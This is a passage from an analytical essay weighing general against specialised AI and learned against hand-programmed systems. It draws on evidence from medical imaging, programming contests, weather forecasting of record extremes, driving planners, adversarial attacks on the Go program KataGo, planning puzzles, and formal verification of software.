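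The researchers then gave the general models a little further training on each task. For diagnosis, they left the general image model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it. They scored diagnosis by the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On one set of chest X-rays, the average for the general models rose from 50.4 to 84.5 per cent. The adapted general models beat the unadapted medical ones by an average of 18 points across the diagnostic tests and by 9 points in answering questions.

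That comparison favours the general models, since only they were trained on the task, but a hospital with some labelled images of its own could realistically face that choice. When Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds of model and tested them on types of image outside the medical models' original training, the general models led by 5 points in diagnosis and 6 in answering questions. The intervals for both leads reached down to about zero, so the safer conclusion is that medical training gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar images.

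El-Mhamdi and colleagues judge how general a model is by the tasks that users can request. The "general" models that won the diagnostic tests were no longer general by this measure. A general image model with a classifier for one eye disease on top can only diagnose that disease. The result is therefore evidence against focus during training, which Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, but it supports the claim that narrow tools can do the job. A developer can train a model broadly and sell a narrow product based on it, but the security problems remain because the product still contains a large model trained on data from the web.

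Two smaller studies of medical text also found little benefit from specialising. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a version that other researchers had trained further on medicine. The general model scored 76.1 per cent and the medical one 74.1 at choosing the right definition of a medical term from five, a difference small enough to be chance. They scored 58.8 and 53.1 per cent at judging whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon, where guessing would score 50. The medical model had called an ordinary term jargon in 367 of the 368 cases where it was wrong and the general model was right. It was also overconfident, which would make its mistakes harder for a user to catch.

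In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine general and eight medical models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, and reported that the general ones did better. The groups were poorly matched, because some of the medical models were built to summarise or simplify documents, and one to pick out medical terms in Chinese. In the closest pair, two versions of Llama 3, the general one scored 57.5 and 59.7 per cent on two sets of exam questions, and the medical one 53.7 and 57.2.

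Many of these "specialised" models are general models that have been trained further. This makes the pairs easy to match, but the experiments then measure the value of that particular extra training. A poor result may show only that the extra training was poor. It may also reflect how much medicine the general model had already learned from its original text. In an early example from finance, the data company Bloomberg instead trained a model, BloombergGPT, from scratch in 2023 on a mix of financial and general text. It reported that the model beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. All those models are now obsolete, so the comparison is only of historical interest.

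### Programming contests

OpenAI compared a specialised system, o1-ioi, with a later general model, o3, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It built o1-ioi from o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. To specialise o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave it extra training on programming and a hand-designed strategy for selecting which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups with a scoring formula. It then submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest parts. o3 used no such strategy.

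OpenAI also estimated how each system would have been rated on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the published tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

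At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field, under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. Submitting its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So it could often write a good enough program but could not pick it out within 50 submissions. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems under the usual limit. It had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

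This is good evidence that training can replace a hand-made strategy, but it is not a clean test of general against specialised systems, because OpenAI trained o3 for longer and used newer data for the version that took the Olympiad problems. The company was also reporting on its own products. In Goldfeder and colleagues' terms, o1 improved through both domain knowledge (the selection strategy) and domain focus (the extra programming practice). A better general model soon overtook the specialised o1, but a specialised version of o3 might have done better still.

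Other teams have continued to specialise. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, report a gold-medal result on the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They generate many programs, group them by behaviour and rank the groups, a method much like the one that o3 did without. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes fuller specialisation, with selected problems, further training and repeated correction of each answer. Contest programming suits these methods because a computer can run a program and check it, whereas a legal contract, for example, cannot be tested this way.

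### Protein structure

AlphaFold is the best example in favour of specialised models. Its developers designed both the network and its training for one scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Even a paper on the safety of general systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), says AlphaFold understands proteins far better than any human does.

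AlphaFold differs from the medical language models in ways that may explain its success. It was trained from the start on protein sequences and structures, rather than adapted from a chatbot, and it outputs positions in space. A model trained mainly on text would be unlikely to master such data. Medical exam questions are text, like a general language model's training data. Specialising from the start therefore seems most justified where a task has its own kind of data and a precise measure of success.

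AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, is broader than its predecessor. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. These tasks differ but depend on much of the same chemistry, so training on them together should help. The system is still narrow by ordinary standards, since it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

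Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system for folding both proteins and laundry would not match AlphaFold at proteins unless it contained something like a specialist, perhaps a separate part of the network for proteins. That exception makes the claim hard to test, because if a general system did match AlphaFold, they could say that it had specialised internally. Their claim would then be about how to design networks, and a user who wanted one system for everything could accept it.

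### Routine work and cost

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that agents waste money by sending every request to a large general model. Most of an agent's requests are repetitive, such as extracting a date from an email or filling in the fields that a program expects. A model that always uses the required format is better for these tasks than one that can produce many formats but occasionally uses the wrong one. The paper estimates that a model with seven billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion.

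The saving depends on what share of requests the small models can handle. If all requests are the same size and small models handle them at a twentieth of the price, moving half of an agent's requests to them cuts the bill by about 48 per cent, and moving 90 per cent cuts it by about 86 per cent. The paper estimates the replaceable share from short case studies of popular open-source agents. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but establishing that a request is replaceable would require replacing it and measuring how often the agent still finishes its job, because small drops in accuracy per request add up. If a job takes twenty requests that fail independently, raising the failure rate per request from 0.5 to 1 per cent lowers the share of jobs without a failure from about 90 to 82 per cent.

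NVIDIA has an interest in the answer. The paper uses the company's own small models as evidence and recommends its software for running them. But NVIDIA also sells the chips that run the largest models, so it would not obviously gain if customers switched to small ones. The paper acknowledges one weakness in its economic case, which is that a specialised model may stand idle while a central provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers. It leaves open which arrangement is cheaper.

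The proposal also depends on general models more than its title implies. Many of the small models it recommends are general-purpose models with fewer parameters, which become specialised only when developers train them on one task. The paper suggests recording 10,000 to 100,000 examples of an agent's requests and a large model's answers, sorting them into recurring tasks, and training a small model to replace the large one on each task. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also favours small models, recommends large ones only for difficult reasoning and for judgements that affect safety. Both papers give good reasons to use general models less, but their proposals still require them.

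### What a benchmark score leaves out

The model that wins a comparison may still not be good enough for a particular job. The best general model got almost half of the science questions wrong, and web search raised its score only to 56.1 per cent, so a laboratory could not rely on it to interpret results unaided. A specialised model that loses a comparison may still be good enough for its own job. An office that uses a small model to extract dates from emails, for example, does not need it to pass a medical exam.

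To find out whether a tool suffices, people must decide what error rate they can accept, then measure the tool's error rate where they will use it. Zhong and colleagues list what their tests leave out, including whether the models' confidence is justified, how doctors work with the models and what happens to patients. They also did not measure how many labelled images a hospital would need before an adapted general model outperformed a medical one. A clinic with only twenty images might do better with the medical model.

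### Tasks that nobody planned for

Even if a narrow tool suffices for every task on a list, defenders of general systems can reply that the list is incomplete. Lighthill's list of what people would want from computers, for example, left out writing software. Some tasks also span several specialties. On the science test, the 28 models averaged 38.6 per cent on questions within one discipline and 32.0 per cent on questions that spanned several. The mixed questions were harder, but these averages combine general and specialised models, so they do not show that the specialised models' scores fell further.

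Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect "transformative benefits" from artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They suggest that merely automating present human abilities, at much greater speed and scale, could produce results beyond anything people now accomplish. They also find it plausible that automated research would lead to more and better AI systems, which would speed up research further. These forecasts come from a company trying to build such a system. If they are right, a collection of narrow tools that needs people to specify each task would miss much of the benefit, though the same acceleration would leave people less time to notice and correct problems.

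El-Mhamdi and colleagues recognise the danger of specialising too far. They call it hypertelia, a biological term for the growth of an organ beyond its usefulness, as with antlers too heavy for the deer. A tool that fits one set of circumstances too closely may fail when those circumstances change. They therefore want proven mechanisms to guide specialisation, and suggest that people deciding how to divide the work could learn from how the professions specialised. Their suggestion is less helpful for a question whose field becomes clear only after someone has answered it.

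Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to judge systems by how quickly they can learn a new task. Their goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to do anything people do better than they can, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. Even if such a system trained a separate specialised model for each task, anyone who could ask it to do all of these tasks would in effect be using a general-purpose learning machine.

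## Learned and hand-programmed systems tested on the same task

Nearly all the models in those comparisons were learned, so the results have little bearing on the argument from error. The direct test is to give learned and hand-programmed systems the same task and score them the same way. Researchers have done this for weather forecasting, simulated driving and planning puzzles. Go is a slightly different case because no hand-written program plays it nearly as well as learned ones do, but an experiment with Go shows how badly a very strong learned system can fail.

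The learned systems for weather, driving and Go are all narrow, so their mistakes are evidence about learning but not about generality. Only the planning puzzles involve general language models.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines recent observations with an earlier short forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Scientists also write approximate formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a box. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF),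 uses boxes about 9 km across.

A learned model can forecast the weather without these equations. Developers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines decades of observations with a physics model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later. Training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the reanalysis. To forecast ten days ahead, the computer feeds each prediction back in as the next input. ECMWF trained one such network on reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 and on its own analyses for 2016 to 2023 (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The network has 229 million parameters and a grid of about 30 km.

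The learned forecast still depends on hand-programmed physics, because a physics model helped produce the training data and helps produce the analysis from which each new forecast starts. If the learned model outperforms the physics model, it replaces one part of the work, and forecasters still need the physics equations for the rest.

On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put its learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily use beside its physics model, the IFS. ECMWF (2025) estimated that an AIFS forecast used about a thousandth of the energy of an IFS forecast. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the IFS's. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent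 better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice.

These results on new data are good but uneven. Lang and Magnusson's scorecard for March 2024 to the end of February 2025 shows gains of up to 25 per cent for some quantities, but the physics ensemble was still better at predicting wind speed at weather stations and temperature high in the atmosphere. The learned system also made some odd errors, such as predicting traces of rain in deserts and occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea. It predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS does, but tends to underestimate their strength.

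A single weather event is weak evidence of which ensemble is better, as two events in April 2025 show. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated it, the learned one by more, possibly because of its coarser grid. Two weeks later, during a heatwave in France, the learned ensemble came closer to the observed temperatures.

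### Record-breaking weather

Extreme weather is the most informative test because it barely affects average scores. Suppose one forecast in a thousand concerns a record, and errors are initially the same size for all forecasts. A model that doubles the error on records but cuts it by 5 per cent everywhere else still lowers the average error by almost 5 per cent. A learned model also has the fewest examples of record weather, whereas the equations of motion still apply beyond the historical record. People most need a warning when the weather exceeds anything they have prepared for.

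In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, results first released in August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested learned and physics-based forecasts on record-breaking weather. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in the reanalysis for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later weather that broke those records. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, counting each grid point and time separately. The learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast over the whole year, but the physics forecast was better on the records at almost every lead time.

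The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near its most extreme training example. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation. Erich Fischer told Carbon Brief, in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly.

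Later work has weakened that conclusion. The learned models in the study each gave a single value and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 90 per cent chance of being 38°C and a 10 per cent chance of being 42°C. The average is 38.4°C. This forecast is based on the exact odds, yet it is 3.6 degrees too low on days when the record falls. Someone who always predicted 42°C would have no error on record days, but would raise a false alarm nine times out of ten. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

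Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the record. The physics model won again. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) complicates that result. It compared models under several scores on the weather of 2022. The physics model missed 47 per cent of heat records, and 65 per cent of the heat records it predicted did not happen. Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, missed 73 per cent, but only 29 per cent of its predictions were false alarms. The physics model generally won when the score covered only the records that occurred. The learned models won at longer forecast ranges under a score that also counts false alarms and weights them more heavily than misses.

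Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted records. That fault is easier to correct than an inability to extrapolate, and the choice of model then depends on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a false alarm.

Ensembles avoid much of the difficulty because they give probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, the better of the learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction, fitted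 to the physics ensemble's forecasts for 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, although the learned ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. The hand-written physics therefore competed much better with a small learned correction than it did alone.

The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. For 2022, the ERA5 reanalysis contains 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The operational learned ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when Wessel and colleagues checked them against the operational analysis, which Google had also used to train them. They lost to the physics ensemble on some scores when checked against ERA5. They won again, by a smaller margin, when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

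*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) moved the threshold further, to weather well outside the local historical range. Four learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble at almost every distance beyond the record for heat and cold, but the results for wind were mixed. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record (measured by how much each month's maximum varies from year to year), only 28 cases remained, some of them probably from the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61 per cent better than the physics ensemble overall at that threshold, but 18 per cent worse on the 28 cases themselves. The whole advantage came from giving less probability to extreme heat that did not occur.

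The single-value models therefore did better on average than on records, partly because of what they were trained to predict. The newer ensembles do not show this gap for heat, but strong winds and cyclone intensity remain weaker points. None of these studies can show how the models would perform in weather unlike anything in their training data, since a record in one place may resemble ordinary weather somewhere else. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have resembled past extremes in other regions. Meteorologists call an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record a "gray swan", and a test on one year of real weather includes few, if any. ECMWF runs both learned and hand-programmed systems.

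### Driving in simulation

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that computes where the car should go over the next few seconds. The easiest way to test one is to run it on recorded traffic and measure how far its plan is from the path the human driver took. In this method, called open-loop scoring, the plan never affects what happens next. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator moves the car according to the plan, and the planner then makes another plan for the new situation.

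The difference matters most for planners that learn by imitating people. If such a planner drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it has few examples of how to recover, because careful drivers seldom get that close, and its next plan may be worse. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, reports that learned planners did best in open loop but had trouble in closed loop for this reason. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. An at-fault collision can reduce it to zero.

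In 2023, a hand-programmed planner called PDM-Closed outperformed learned planners on the driving benchmark nuPlan. It generates candidate manoeuvres using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front, and picks the one with the highest score. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that rule-based planners did well in closed loop, where the planner controls a simulated car, while planners trained to imitate human drivers did badly. It also reports a partial trade-off between driving well in closed loop and scoring well in open loop, where plans are compared with recorded human driving.

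Open-loop scores can be badly misleading, because a system that is unfit to drive can still score well. On nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, a small network that receives only the car's own state, with no view of the road, came within an average of 0.35 metres of the human path. UniAD, a well-known learned system that processes camera images, was off by about 0.65 metres.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects later nuPlan results and adds planners that Look built from textbook methods. In the table, "replayed" means the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and "reacting" means they respond to the planner's car.

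| Planner | Kind | Val14, replayed | Val14, reacting | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-programmed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | hand-programmed | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| PLUTO | learned, with rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
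| Diffusion Planner with refinement | learned, with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

Among these planners, only hybrids of learned and hand-written parts beat PDM-Closed, the hand-written program, on ordinary scenes. Diffusion Planner with refinement beats it in all four columns, and PLUTO beats it in three. Both use hand-written rules to select or adjust the network's output. Without the rules, Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed only on the hard scenes with replayed traffic. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scores slightly below PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenes.

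The designers of the hard scenes chose ones that were hard for PDM-Closed, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar situations. Look's textbook planner, which is also hand-programmed, does much better on them. PDM-Closed does have one advantage, because it ranks its candidates with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring, while Look's planners use their own criteria.

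The reacting cars in the simulation follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed also relies on, and this may favour rule-based planners. Diffusion Planner loses about seven points on each set when the traffic reacts, perhaps because those cars do not behave like the human drivers in its training data. Replayed cars do not respond to anything, and objects can appear suddenly in front of a planner that drives faster than the original driver did.

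nuPlan also gives every planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and a detailed map. Real cars have to get this information from sensors, and in practice they use learned networks to recognise what the cameras see. Look therefore ran a second test in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. He kept UniAD's learned perception and replaced only its planner. Nine of his sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. He had not tuned any of them for this simulator.

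The best textbook planner did particularly well when a stationary car blocked its way, hitting it in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage over UniAD's planner against cars that deliberately steered at it. Fourteen of the sixteen textbook planners completed less of the route than UniAD's, so part of their lower collision rate came from driving slowly. WA-JEPA, a learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the textbook planners.

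This is one researcher's preprint, and UniAD is not the strongest learned system he lists. The preprint still shows that a learned planner can hit a stationary car that its own perception has detected, a mistake that a simple written rule can prevent. But no planner in the preprint is close to reliable. A few hundred difficult scenarios help find faults, but they do not measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Robotaxi crash records are better evidence of that.

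### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself, and at its stronger settings it plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by leading it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

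The adversary is plainly not the best Go player in the world, but the Elo formula would rank it first by a wide margin, because a player who wins 97 per cent of games is rated about 600 points above the opponent. Elo ratings measure strength as a single quantity, and KataGo's rating came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo trained partly on games against such adversaries, but this training did not remove the underlying weakness. That is more troubling than the original defeat, because the usual reply to an error by a learned system is that developers can add examples of it to the training data.

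The gap between average performance and performance on unusual inputs is larger in Go than in the other cases, but the 97 per cent figure is KataGo's loss rate against an opponent that has searched for its weaknesses. KataGo might play ordinary opponents for years without meeting the problem. The result matters most for jobs such as detecting fraud, where people profit from finding mistakes. It matters less for weather forecasting, where there is no opponent, and for driving, where most drivers are not trying to cause a crash. A fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a system will detect fraud, because an attacker can keep trying new methods until one works.

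Attackers also find flaws in hand-written software. Evidence that those flaws are easier to repair would support the argument from error more, and the failed defence of KataGo suggests that they are. But Wang and colleagues did not run the same test on a hand-programmed system, and such a test would have little practical use in Go, because a hand-written program would lose to ordinary strong players even without KataGo's weakness.

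### Planning puzzles

In a planning puzzle, a solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Researchers describe such puzzles in a formal language, listing the objects, the permitted actions and the conditions for each action. A classical planner is a hand-programmed search program that works on any puzzle written in this language, so it is broader than a program written only for Blocksworld but much narrower than a language model.

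Early language models did badly on planning puzzles, especially disguised ones. Researchers disguise a puzzle by changing its words but not its structure, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "stack" "overcome". According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced disguised puzzles to the international planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't depend on a puzzle's subject. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of the words, so the disguise doesn't affect it.

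In tests published from 2022 to 2024, language models solved far fewer planning puzzles when familiar puzzles were disguised with different words. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests for language models, reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld puzzles disguised with misleading words and 12 of 600 disguised with random ones. Even on ordinary Blocksworld, the best conventional language model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved only 62.6 per cent, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every puzzle almost instantly. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained on planning that would begin a disguised puzzle, then go back to the actions of the familiar version.

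The gap has narrowed fast. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new puzzles of eight kinds. Some were far harder than those in the earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks. A separate program checked every plan from a language model and counted any plan with an invalid step as a failure. They have since extended the study to newer models.

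| Solver | Kind | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |

Every language model that solved any puzzles did worse on the disguised ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 out of 245. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised puzzles of four of the eight kinds despite the disguise. But it lost seven puzzles in total on those four kinds and seven on the other four, so recognition cannot account for most of its success. The disguised puzzles are still only a mild test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because renaming leaves a puzzle's structure unchanged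 and the competition's puzzle types are public.

The two systems' relative performance also varied widely by kind of puzzle, which can't be seen from the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 puzzles about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who used the better system for each kind of puzzle would have solved at least 279 of the 360, far more than either system solved alone.

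The planners and the language models also had unequal resources. Each planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per puzzle, and often needed only seconds. The language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips and used far more energy. The best language model now solves slightly more puzzles than the planners, but a classical planner may still be the obvious choice for a company that has to plan thousands of deliveries a day.

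The two kinds of solver also fail differently. A classical planner that cannot solve a puzzle usually runs out of time or memory, and any plan it does produce is valid if the program is correct. A language model can produce a plan that looks sensible but contains an impossible step. A simple program can catch this by checking each step and rejecting bad plans, which leaves the user without a plan, as when the planner runs out of time. Neither the planner nor the checker can detect a mismatch between the formal description and the real warehouse or road network. Someone had already written a correct description for these tests, but writing one may be the hardest part of solving a planning problem outside them.

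## What proof and testing can establish

The argument from error assumes that people can check a hand-written program more thoroughly than a learned one. People can test both kinds, so hand-written programs have had their clearest advantage in formal verification, which covers every permitted input.

A program that returns the larger of two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A proof that the program is correct needs only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program correctly returns the first. Otherwise, it correctly returns the second.

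The proof needs a specification, which here requires that the result be at least as large as both inputs and that it equal one of them. The second requirement is easy to forget. Without it, someone could prove that a program meets the specification even if the program always returns the largest number the machine can hold.

### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use the memory and the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, a notation for the processor's own instructions. The team wrote a formal description of how the kernel should respond to every request. They then proved that the C code can never do anything the description does not allow.

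The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C, which is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

The original proof, reported in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to the rules about which program may access what. The seL4 project therefore no longer needs to trust the compiler, but it warns that faults may remain in the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's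 caches. Trustworthy Systems adds that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved. The seL4 developers still run tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler, including those that engineers use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

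One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Its errors were outside the proof. Six bugs that led to wrong translations were in the unverified part that first reads the program. Two more problems arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce a number too large to fit, but a separate program, the assembler, caught the mistake.

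CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. They had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence for the value of proof, because the other compilers were also hand-written, often by very good teams.

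Testing and repair also greatly improved the unverified compilers. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through GCC, a widely used free compiler, and a newer version of CompCert. He found one error in GCC and none in CompCert. A second million programs revealed no errors in GCC, its rival Clang or CompCert. But a different test generator found simple arithmetic errors in GCC and in LLVM, the software on which Clang is built. Regehr expects any new generator to find bugs that Csmith cannot, because each generator depends on many small choices, such as how long to make a function, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. Even a million passed tests are weak evidence about how a compiler handles programs that the generator rarely or never produces.

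### Three billion hours without a failure

Most programs have no such proof, so engineers have to rely largely on tests. Suppose that a system, learned or hand-written, fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, that chance must be at most 5 per cent:

e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ

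To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 34 years.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made a similar calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures. A test that could reliably tell it from a system ten times worse would have to continue until the third failure, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

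Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

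These figures are for a system that makes ten decisions a second, as a flight computer does. If a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, meeting the same target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. Testing can therefore establish very high reliability for systems that act rarely, if the test inputs resemble those in use and someone can tell whether each output is right.

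By the same calculation, Smith's Aviation would have needed about 30 million trial landings without a failure to support, at 95 per cent confidence, its claim of less than one failure in ten million. It must therefore have relied on more than trials. To claim such reliability, engineers need an argument from how the system works, and for physical equipment that argument often depends on having spare parts.

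### Programs that fail together

If an aircraft has three copies of a component and they wear out independently, the other two can outvote one that fails. Three copies of the same program would all make the same mistake, so in N-version programming separate teams write different programs from one specification. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three programs will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of this happening in an hour is about one in 100 million. Engineers could then show that the whole system is extremely reliable by testing each program only moderately.

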